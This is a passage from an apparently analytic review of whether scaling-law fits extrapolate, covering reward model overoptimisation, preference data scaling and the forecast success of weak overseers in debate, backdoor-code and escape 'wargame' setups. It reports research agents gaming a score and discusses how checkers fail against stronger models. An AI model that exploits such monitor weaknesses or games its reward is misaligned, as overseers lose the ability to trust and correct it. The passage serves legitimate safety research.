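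Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, has drawn a similar conclusion about the newest models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models and discussed whether developers could use loss to decide when to slow down. According to a Chinese news report by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that recent growth in capability has come mainly from algorithmic progress, so a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models.

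Loss is also an incomplete measure, because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. 机器之心 gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

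GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models and scores below both o1 and o3. A curve that predicts capability from pretraining loss alone could not have ranked these models correctly. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool and recommends it for the narrower purpose of forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

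Trends over time combine compute, data and methods, so they can bend when any of these changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed body of code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line gives a drop of 0.017 over the following nine months, while the new slope gives 0.117. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, so a forecaster could not have assumed that the acceleration in loss applied equally to the index.

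### What the accurate forecasts had in common

How far a fit was extrapolated explains less of its success or failure than one might expect. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss succeeded across four orders of magnitude of compute, while six of the inverse-scaling trends reversed within one order of magnitude. A shorter extrapolation is safer, other things being equal, but it gives little protection when the trend can reverse.

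The choice of quantity seems to matter most. The accurate forecasts were nearly all for loss, or for something built to behave like it, such as the logarithm of a pass rate. The training recipe seems to matter next. The 2020 study used the same number of warm-up steps for every run, which was part of the problem because those steps took up a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Marin uses a formula to set the model's shape and learning rate for each compute budget, so that a small run is a faithful scaled-down version of a large one. Having more runs also helps. The particle-physics forecast used 136 tuned combinations, far more than most safety studies have the budget for. These were trained for the purpose, whereas safety researchers usually have to use whatever model sizes a developer has released.

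The published record probably overstates how often extrapolated fits succeed. Developers have little reason to publicise a failed forecast, and outsiders learned of the GPT-4 forecast only after it had worked. Forecasts published before the training run finishes avoid this selection bias, but there are still too few to calculate a success rate.

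## How far can reward model fits be extrapolated?

Researchers have fitted curves to reward models along several axes, including how hard a developer optimises against the score, how many comparisons the reward model learned from and how large it is. The best-known fit correctly predicted data that nobody had yet collected, but it extrapolated less far than it seems. Fits along the other axes have been tested less stringently or not at all.

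### Learning from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score r, instead of the next word. Its training data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 depends only on the difference between the two scores:

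P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the loss, which is the average of −log P for the answers people preferred. Throughout this section, log is the natural logarithm. A model that has learned nothing gives every pair 50% and has a loss of 0.693.

Accuracy is a cruder measure because it reflects only how often the model ranks the two answers correctly, regardless of whether it scores the better one higher by 0.01 or by 10.

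A reward model's accuracy cannot reach 100% because people disagree about which answer is better. If 70% of people prefer answer A, the best a model can do on that pair is to pick A every time and match 70% of the labels. The highest possible accuracy on a whole test set is the average of these majority shares across all pairs.

This ceiling can be low. *TASTE* (2026) collected judgements of AI-generated graphic designs from panels of five designers, and an average panel member agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time. A model that got every clear pair right and guessed on the split ones would score 76.7%, the dataset's accuracy cap, which implies that designers were split on about 47% of the pairs. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign of an error, such as test data leaking into training.

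People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each judgement matches a stable preference with probability q, independently of the other. Then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8. Even a model that knew everyone's stable preferences would match only about 80% of the labels. (With 75 comparisons, the 68% has a standard error of about five points.)

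The ceiling also depends on how researchers collect the labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) raised the share of unanimous judgements about correctness from 61% to 75% by improving the instructions for its three annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels reflect no underlying preference, while some disagreement comes from real differences in values. A reward model given the annotator's identity could account for differences in values, but scaling it up would not help it predict arbitrary answers. A fit of accuracy against scale therefore needs a ceiling, and a ceiling estimated on one dataset may be wrong for another.

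The training loss has a floor for the same reason. If people split two to one on every pair, the lowest possible loss would be 0.64, barely better than guessing. Reward model fits sometimes leave the floor out. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) pre-trains reward models to tell the outputs of different language models apart, and fits a plain power law to their validation loss. It calls the R² of 0.9886 an excellent match and recommends such fits for predicting larger models. But two language models sometimes give the same answer, so a reward model of any size must have some loss.

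### Optimising against an imperfect score

Gold reward can fall when a model optimises too hard against the proxy. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to fit curves to the effect.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge, because human judges would have had to provide too many labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

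They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers of the optimised model. It is zero at the start and grows as the answers become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for gold reward are

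best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Both rise to a peak and then fall. A larger β brings the peak closer and makes it lower.

One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers, with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold scores for a single question rise and fall like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

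Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and gold reward never falls. It falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, a proxy that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mostly responsible for β.

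### How far the test went

Gao and colleagues chose the functional form for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well. Because they had fixed the form before collecting the new data, this was an advance prediction, which is rare for fits of safety quantities.

However, the extrapolation went only 30% past the data in d, the variable on the fitted curve's axis. A 60-fold increase in n raises the KL divergence from 5.9 to 10.0, and d from 2.4 to 3.2.

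The reinforcement learning form had a weaker test. Gao and colleagues fitted its parameters to the early part of each run and predicted the rest, but they had not chosen the form in advance. They had also tried d(α − β·log(1 + d)), which behaves more sensibly near zero, and dropped it because it extrapolated substantially worse. If researchers choose a form partly because it extrapolates well on certain runs, its success on those runs is not independent evidence.

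"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports less confidence in several other fits. The paper found no satisfactory curve for the proxy score, and its fits underestimated that score at high KL divergence. α and β varied less smoothly with the amount of preference data than with reward model size. The paper also excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were off the trend and barely better than chance. Excluding them is reasonable, but it means the trend has a lower limit, and it may also have an upper one.

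Even the trend with reward model size is risky to extend. Across a thousandfold range of sizes, β fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the parameter count. If extended far enough, that line reaches zero, which would mean that a large enough reward model could withstand unlimited optimisation, but nothing in the data supports that. Gao and colleagues advise caution because their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect that the curves may break down for models that can.

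A newer approach predicts the best-of-n curve from measurements of the reward model's errors. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) did this for 15 combinations of task and reward model, after setting one scale parameter for each task. The predictions were off by 2.9% on average, and R² was above 0.9 in 13 cases. In the other two, the reward model was so easy to exploit that the curve was almost flat, leaving little to explain but noise. R² was therefore least informative in the cases most worrying for safety. The test also stopped at n = 30, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000.

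### Two curves with the same peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the same effect in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each under seven settings that allowed different amounts of drift from the original model. They scored the models by the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary, rather than by a gold reward.

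Quality rose and then fell here too, and the logarithmic form fitted well. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form. The logarithmic form and the quadratic in d lead to very different forecasts past the peak.

To compare them, let t be the distance d divided by its value at the peak. Setting the slope to zero at the peak removes α and β, and the gain as a share of the peak gain becomes

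quadratic: 2t − t²

logarithmic: t(1 − log t)

| Distance relative to the peak | Quadratic in d | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.5 | −125% | 21% |

At twice the peak distance, the quadratic form predicts no gain, while the logarithmic form predicts 61% of the peak gain. A developer who had overshot the peak could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the training was still worthwhile, depending on which form they used.

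Curves matched at the peak also differ somewhat within the data, and a researcher would fit each one freely, but the gap remains even then. A quadratic fitted to six points on the logarithmic curve, from a quarter of the peak distance to one and a half times it, misses those points by at most 13% of the peak gain. At twice the peak distance, it still predicts only 7% of the peak gain.

Gao and colleagues also tried d(α − β·d^γ), which is the quadratic when γ = 1 and approaches the logarithmic form as γ shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.5, 34% of the peak gain would remain at twice the peak distance. Choosing between the two forecasts therefore requires estimating γ, which is hard without data from well past the peak. Collecting such data takes little compute compared with training a larger model, because it only requires optimising an existing one further. Neither curve can hold indefinitely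 for a win rate, which cannot fall below zero.

Results don't carry over between optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A safe KL limit found with best-of-n therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning.

### How much more preference data would help

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied the number of comparisons, M. Their gold judge was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their main proxies had 0.6 billion. They trained ten proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

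They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward. This measures the best result available to someone who knows exactly which n is best. A real developer cannot see the gold reward, so they would usually do worse.

Straight-line fits to the ten results had an R² of 0.992 against √(log M), 0.990 against log M, 0.803 against √M and 0.571 against M. The data therefore rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. The table compares those two forms under other conditions. Noisy labels are random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the gold judge's ranking. Tilting is an idealised version of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores. The p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

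| Proxy size | Labels | Method | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.392 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
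| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxies slightly better than √(log M) does. For the larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) fits better by a statistically significant margin. Human labels are noisy, so the rows with noisy labels are closer to real use, but none of the noisy rows shown can tell us which form is better.

Aouad and colleagues prefer √(log M) because they can derive it. In their model, the gold reward of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p suits any given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is therefore the highest of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve grows like σ√(2·log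 m). This gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

By a similar argument, the gain is at most σ√(2K) when the KL divergence is at most K. The smaller limit applies, so more data helps only if the developer also optimises harder. The paper also describes a procedure that comes within a constant factor of these limits.

A derivation is a good reason to prefer one form over another that fits equally well, but this one assumes that rewards are normally distributed. If the probability of high rewards fell more slowly, as in an exponential distribution, the expected maximum would grow like log m and the same argument would support log M. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold scores for four prompts and found a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones in all four, so growth could be slower than either form predicts. The experiment also differs from the model. The proxies scored only answers that had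 not appeared in any of the comparisons, so their gains came from generalising, which the model represents only through the single number p.

The choice of form matters when a developer asks how many comparisons to buy. If two curves, one for each form, agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total gain between those points. But reaching twice that gain requires 150 million comparisons on the log M curve and about 1.2 billion, eight times as many, on the √(log M) curve. Both figures are far beyond any likely labelling budget, so data alone is an expensive way to double the gain under either form. The two forecasts for a fixed number of comparisons are fairly close, with the √(log M) forecast only 11% lower at 150 million.

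The lower end of the range is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved above that number. Aouad and colleagues saw smooth gains from 600 comparisons upwards. They started from newer language models and used a different judge and different prompts, any of which could have changed the threshold.

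### Test loss on different kinds of question

The largest study of reward model scaling, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the trend depends on what the test measures. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons between answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, then measured the loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

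| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Change in loss with more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | reject well-written answers that are wrong, incomplete or off-topic | power-law decline at all three sizes |
| Objective | prefer correct answers in coding, mathematics and factual questions | no improvement at 1.5 billion, mixed at 7 billion, decline at 72 billion |
| Subjective | match the preferences of people or of GPT-4 | soon levels off or rises |

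The adversarial results are encouraging for safety because those tests resemble the tricks a language model learns when it exploits a reward model. The objective results would have misled anyone forecasting from the smaller models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with more training data, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved. With only three model sizes, we can't tell where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the direction changed.

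Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests partly reward style. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, but some of the judges continued to favour long answers. Adjusting for length, lists, headings and bold text made the largest model look better than the middle one on most of these tests. Even with this adjustment, loss did not fall with more training data, which Wang and colleagues do not explain, though noisy labels may contribute.

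They also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers and graded the picks on two automated benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where longer answers tend to win, the largest model peaked at 0.6 million. Estimates of how much data is enough would therefore differ greatly depending on the benchmark, even for the same series of reward models.

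An average can hide such differences even within one test. Among validation pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82% very early and stayed close to that. Where people had preferred the shorter answer, it started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Overall accuracy combines these flat and rising curves, so its slope depends on the share of each kind of pair in the test set.

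The largest model's training loss was not smooth either. It fell steadily until about 12.6 million comparisons and then dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a better way to represent preferences. The drop was an improvement, but the earlier curve showed no sign of it. The remaining data covers less than a tenth of a decade on a logarithmic axis, so a fit to the first 12.6 million comparisons would have failed almost immediately past its range.

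### Does higher accuracy make a better training signal?

Even a perfect forecast of a reward model's accuracy would not be enough to predict how good the language model trained with it will be. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Reinforcement learning compares the scores of answers that the language model is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the training signal is weak, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. The lower bound on the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

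They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models. Five were ordinary, with accuracies of 59% to 66% on the language model's own answers and score variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They made the sixth by squeezing the gold judge's scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Gold reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

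Across the six reward models, the increase in gold reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. These correlations are very uncertain. With six points, the approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 is 0.07 to 0.98, and one of the six models was built to break the link with accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. The proof that accuracy alone cannot guarantee fast improvement is stronger evidence than the correlations.

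Accuracy still matters when optimisation runs longer. Inaccurate reward models are usually easier to exploit, and in these experiments gold reward levelled off sooner with them and could then fall. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar gap in direct training methods, which define an implied reward for each answer. The accuracy of that reward had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries. One method showed a weak positive trend, but only because larger models had both more accurate rewards and better summaries. The trend disappeared among models of the same size. A researcher who plots accuracy against quality across model sizes could therefore find a high correlation that doesn't help them choose between two reward models for the same language model.

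In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that a more accurate reward model can train a worse writer. Their reward models were language models that compared two short stories and named the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but when the judges trained other models to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight settings, according to a fixed gold judge. Even within a single training run, a reasoning judge saved partway through, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

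The reversal may partly reflect the gold judge's biases, because the judge was a verdict-only model from the same family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the writers trained by verdict-only judges in 52.5% of them, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%, which is consistent with no difference. High gold scores also did not rule out obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a writer began with the same line.

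Raychev and colleagues also fitted the gold ratings of 16 combinations of writer and judge, using the logarithms of both model sizes and six fitted coefficients, with an R² of 0.952. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The fit implies that enlarging a reasoning judge from 8 to 14 billion parameters raises the writer's rating by about 93 points, but the measured rating fell by 51. Chance may explain part of the miss, because each combination had only one training run. However, the miss occurred at the last step in judge size, where an extrapolation would begin.

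## How far can fits of oversight quality be extrapolated?

A reward model is one kind of overseer. Others include a judge choosing between two arguments, a small model reading a larger one's code for hidden functions, and a person checking an AI's answer to a science question.

Two things affect an overseer's success rate. A better overseer catches more mistakes, while a more capable system makes mistakes that are harder to catch. A forecast therefore needs a curve for the overseer's skill and another for the skill of the system it oversees. Suppose both rise in a straight line with general capability, with slope m_G for the overseer and m_H for the overseen system. If the overseer has capability g and the other system is more capable by Δ, the overseer's lead is

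a + (m_G − m_H)·g − m_H·Δ

where a is a constant. The lead depends on the gap Δ alone only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, an overseer could cope with a given gap in this generation of models and fail at the same gap in the next. A plot of oversight success against the capability gap assumes equal slopes, usually without saying so.

### Elo scores for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted both curves in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and an opponent (the "Houdini"). Fourteen language models played both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

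They converted these win rates to Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Each model gets two scores in each game, E_G as overseer and E_H as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A lead of 400 points gives the overseer a 91% chance of winning. A computer search finds the scores that make the observed win rates most probable.

The next step relates these game scores to general capability. Engels and colleagues measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that the game score E follows a piecewise-linear curve with two plateaus:

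- E = E1 when the general score g is below g1, because the model is too weak to play
- E = E1 + α(g − g1) between g1 and g2, where α is the slope
- E = E2 above g2, because extra capability no longer helps

This curve was first tested on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs that played against each other. The programs' scores were flat, then rose, then levelled off once they had found the perfect strategy. This supports the curve's shape, but scores in a game with a known perfect strategy have to reach an upper plateau. Scores for judging complicated work may have a plateau at a very different level, or none within reach.

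For the oversight games, the researchers compared four fits: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and a full curve with both plateaus. They chose among these using AIC, which cannot detect an upper plateau that begins beyond the strongest model tested.

### What the overseer had to judge

The table describes the four games and how each score changed with general capability. The last column gives the forecast for a final system 400 general Elo points above the first overseer.

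| Game | What the overseer judges | Overseer's score | Opponent's score | Forecast success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | which of two debaters is defending the right answer | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | which player in a group has a secret role | rises | rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | whether a program contains a hidden function | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | what a simulated AI is planning, and how to respond | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

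These forecasts are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and the forecasts use the number of steps, possibly just one, that gives the best chance of success.

The best forecast, for debate, is only 1.7 points better than the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. Debate still looks much better than the other three games, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe it as having the highest success rate of the four. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises all four results as success rates below 52%. The debate forecast is also based on only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of them, BoolQ, the judge's score was mostly flat.

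Wargames has the lowest forecast even though its slopes favour the overseer. The opponent's score barely changes with capability, so the overseer must start far behind. An overseer can therefore lose nearly every time even when the slopes are in its favour.

The outcome of Wargames also depends on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrates the simulation and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues point out that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. They tried changing the rules so that stronger opponents would do better, but this had little effect.

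### A gap wider than the data

The 14 models had general scores from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap the researchers could test, between the weakest overseer and the strongest opponent, was 274 points. (Debate and Wargames each used 13 of the models.) The headline forecasts are for a gap of 400. If the first overseer is the weakest model, the final system would score 1503, which is 126 points above any model in the study, or 1777 if the first overseer is the strongest.

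Suppose individual models scatter around a fitted line by 50 game points (an invented figure). With the general scores of these 14 models, the usual formula gives the line a standard error of 49 game points at a general score of 1503 and 95 at 1777. The forecast depends on the difference between two such lines, so it is even more uncertain.

The forecasts also assume that no score levels off, although the fitted curve allows for it. This assumption matters for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents in the researchers' games barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The forecast nested success rate of 10.0% requires the opponent to win at least 90% of the time against a single overseer, because nested oversight can always use a single step. Almost all of that decline in the overseer's success rate lies outside the data.

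There is good reason to doubt that the trend would continue. An opponent wins when its altered program works and the overseer fails to notice the alteration. Stronger models won more often because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were no more likely to escape detection. The share of programs that work cannot rise above 100%, so unless stronger models also become better at hiding alterations, the opponent's score has to level off and the forecast is too pessimistic.

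If the overseer's score leveled off instead, the forecast would be too optimistic. The data don't show which score would level off first.

The scoring in Backdoor Code also doesn't count false alarms, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game despite being unusable in practice.

Engels and colleagues list several other limitations. They prompted the models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently. Their games are simpler than real oversight, and Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general capability. They still suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic games, could estimate the probability of losing control of a powerful AI. The method is useful for comparing games, but its forecasts are much too uncertain to estimate that probability. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, so replaying the games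 with newer, stronger models would be a good test of the fitted lines.

### How errors build up over nested steps

Nested oversight multiplies the success rates of its steps, so errors in those rates compound. In a hypothetical chain of four steps where the overseer wins 90% of the time at each, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or 66%.

A 90% success rate corresponds to a lead of 382 Elo points. If the fit overestimates the lead by 100 points, the true success rate is 83.5% at each step and 49% for the whole chain. If it underestimates the lead by 100 points, the true rates are 94% at each step and 78% for the chain. The steps share the same two fitted lines, so their errors mostly go in the same direction and don't average out. An error in a slope also grows along the chain and has the most effect at the last and most capable system.

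The fits also determine how many steps to use. When both slopes are 1, let a be the overseer's lead against an equally capable opponent and Δ the total gap. With n equal steps, the chance of success is

(1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400))^(−n)

The table gives this chance for a gap of 400.

| Steps | No lead (a = 0) | Lead of 400 | Lead of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 94% |
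| 3 | 3.2% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, who must then win more of them. At this gap, extra steps help a little when the game favours the overseer and hurt otherwise. This agrees with Engels and colleagues' more general result that a single step is best in games that favour the opponent.

A plateau could make nesting counterproductive. In the middle column, each of the two steps has a 76% chance. If the second overseer is no better at the game than the first, the second step's chance drops to 50% and the chain's to 38%, which is worse than using one step.

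Multiplying the rates is correct if each is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Engels and colleagues measured their rates on separate pairs of existing models, none of which had been through an earlier step. They note that dependence between steps could make errors larger or smaller. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time overall, the chance that all four succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how their failures overlap.

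Adding more overseers at the same step helps less if they all miss the same mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each mistake its own probability of getting past a check. If each check misses 20% of mistakes on average and the checks are independent, four together miss 0.16%. But if every check misses the same tenth of mistakes, and each misses 11% of the rest, the average is still 20% and four together miss 10%. The paper recommends measuring a verifier on the actual mistakes of the model it will check, since a verifier that does very well on random errors can still miss the model's own.

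### Earlier studies of weak judges

Before anyone fitted Elo curves to weak overseers, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four judge models on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters. Judges with more general capability tended to be more accurate, which is consistent with an upward trend.

By contrast, on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped most when the capability gap between them was moderate. It made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate than when it answered alone, helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and hurt Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. A line fitted through the stronger judges would have wrongly predicted a benefit for Gemma 7B. Stronger debaters made the judge slightly more accurate when only the debaters could read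 the source text, but made little difference on the other tasks.

Results with human overseers may also depend on people knowing things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and concluded that participants' own knowledge, which the model lacked, had probably contributed. The simple oversight methods they tested in their own two studies had no overall benefit.

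### Training a strong model on weak labels

An overseer can also supply the labels that train a stronger model. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

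(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 if the weak labels work as well as correct ones.

Across 22 language tasks, larger strong models recovered more of the gap, often over 50% for the largest, but on chess puzzles larger strong models recovered less than smaller ones. A fit to the language tasks would therefore have had the wrong sign for chess. For reward models, training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

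The same study tested a version of nesting, in which each model labelled data for a slightly larger one. This clearly helped on chess, where wide gaps had been the problem. In preliminary tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all for reward models.

Changes in method can have much larger effects than changes in model size. On the language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

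In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later had nine AI agents search for better methods. On a small pair of Qwen models, two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap in judging chat answers. The agents recovered 97% in five days. However, they could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and some looked for ways to game the score, which makes the 97% harder to interpret.

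Another of the agents' best methods had recovered 78% on the small models, but this large gain did not carry over to a larger model. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's existing knowledge.

### Newer measurements do not follow one line

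Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check the solutions of all 15. A given checker caught a much smaller share of the errors when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Strong solvers make their mistakes inside consistent arguments, without the self-contradictions common in weak solvers' work.

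The checkers still accepted most correct solutions, and an even higher share of those from strong solvers. A checker that accepts every correct solution but rejects only 17% of wrong ones has a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its overall accuracy would still be high on a test set made up mostly of correct solutions.

When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all problems, a checker's balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own ability to solve problems. The line disappeared when they separated the problems by difficulty:

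- On hard problems, accuracy was nearly flat. In mathematics it levelled off at about 65%.
- On medium problems, it rose in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems, it rose in a straight line until the checker could solve about 90% of them, then much more steeply.

The slope of the overall line therefore depends on the mix of problems, as it did in the reward model tests. People will use stronger systems for harder work, and better checkers helped least with harder work in these tests, so extending the overall line would probably give too optimistic a forecast.

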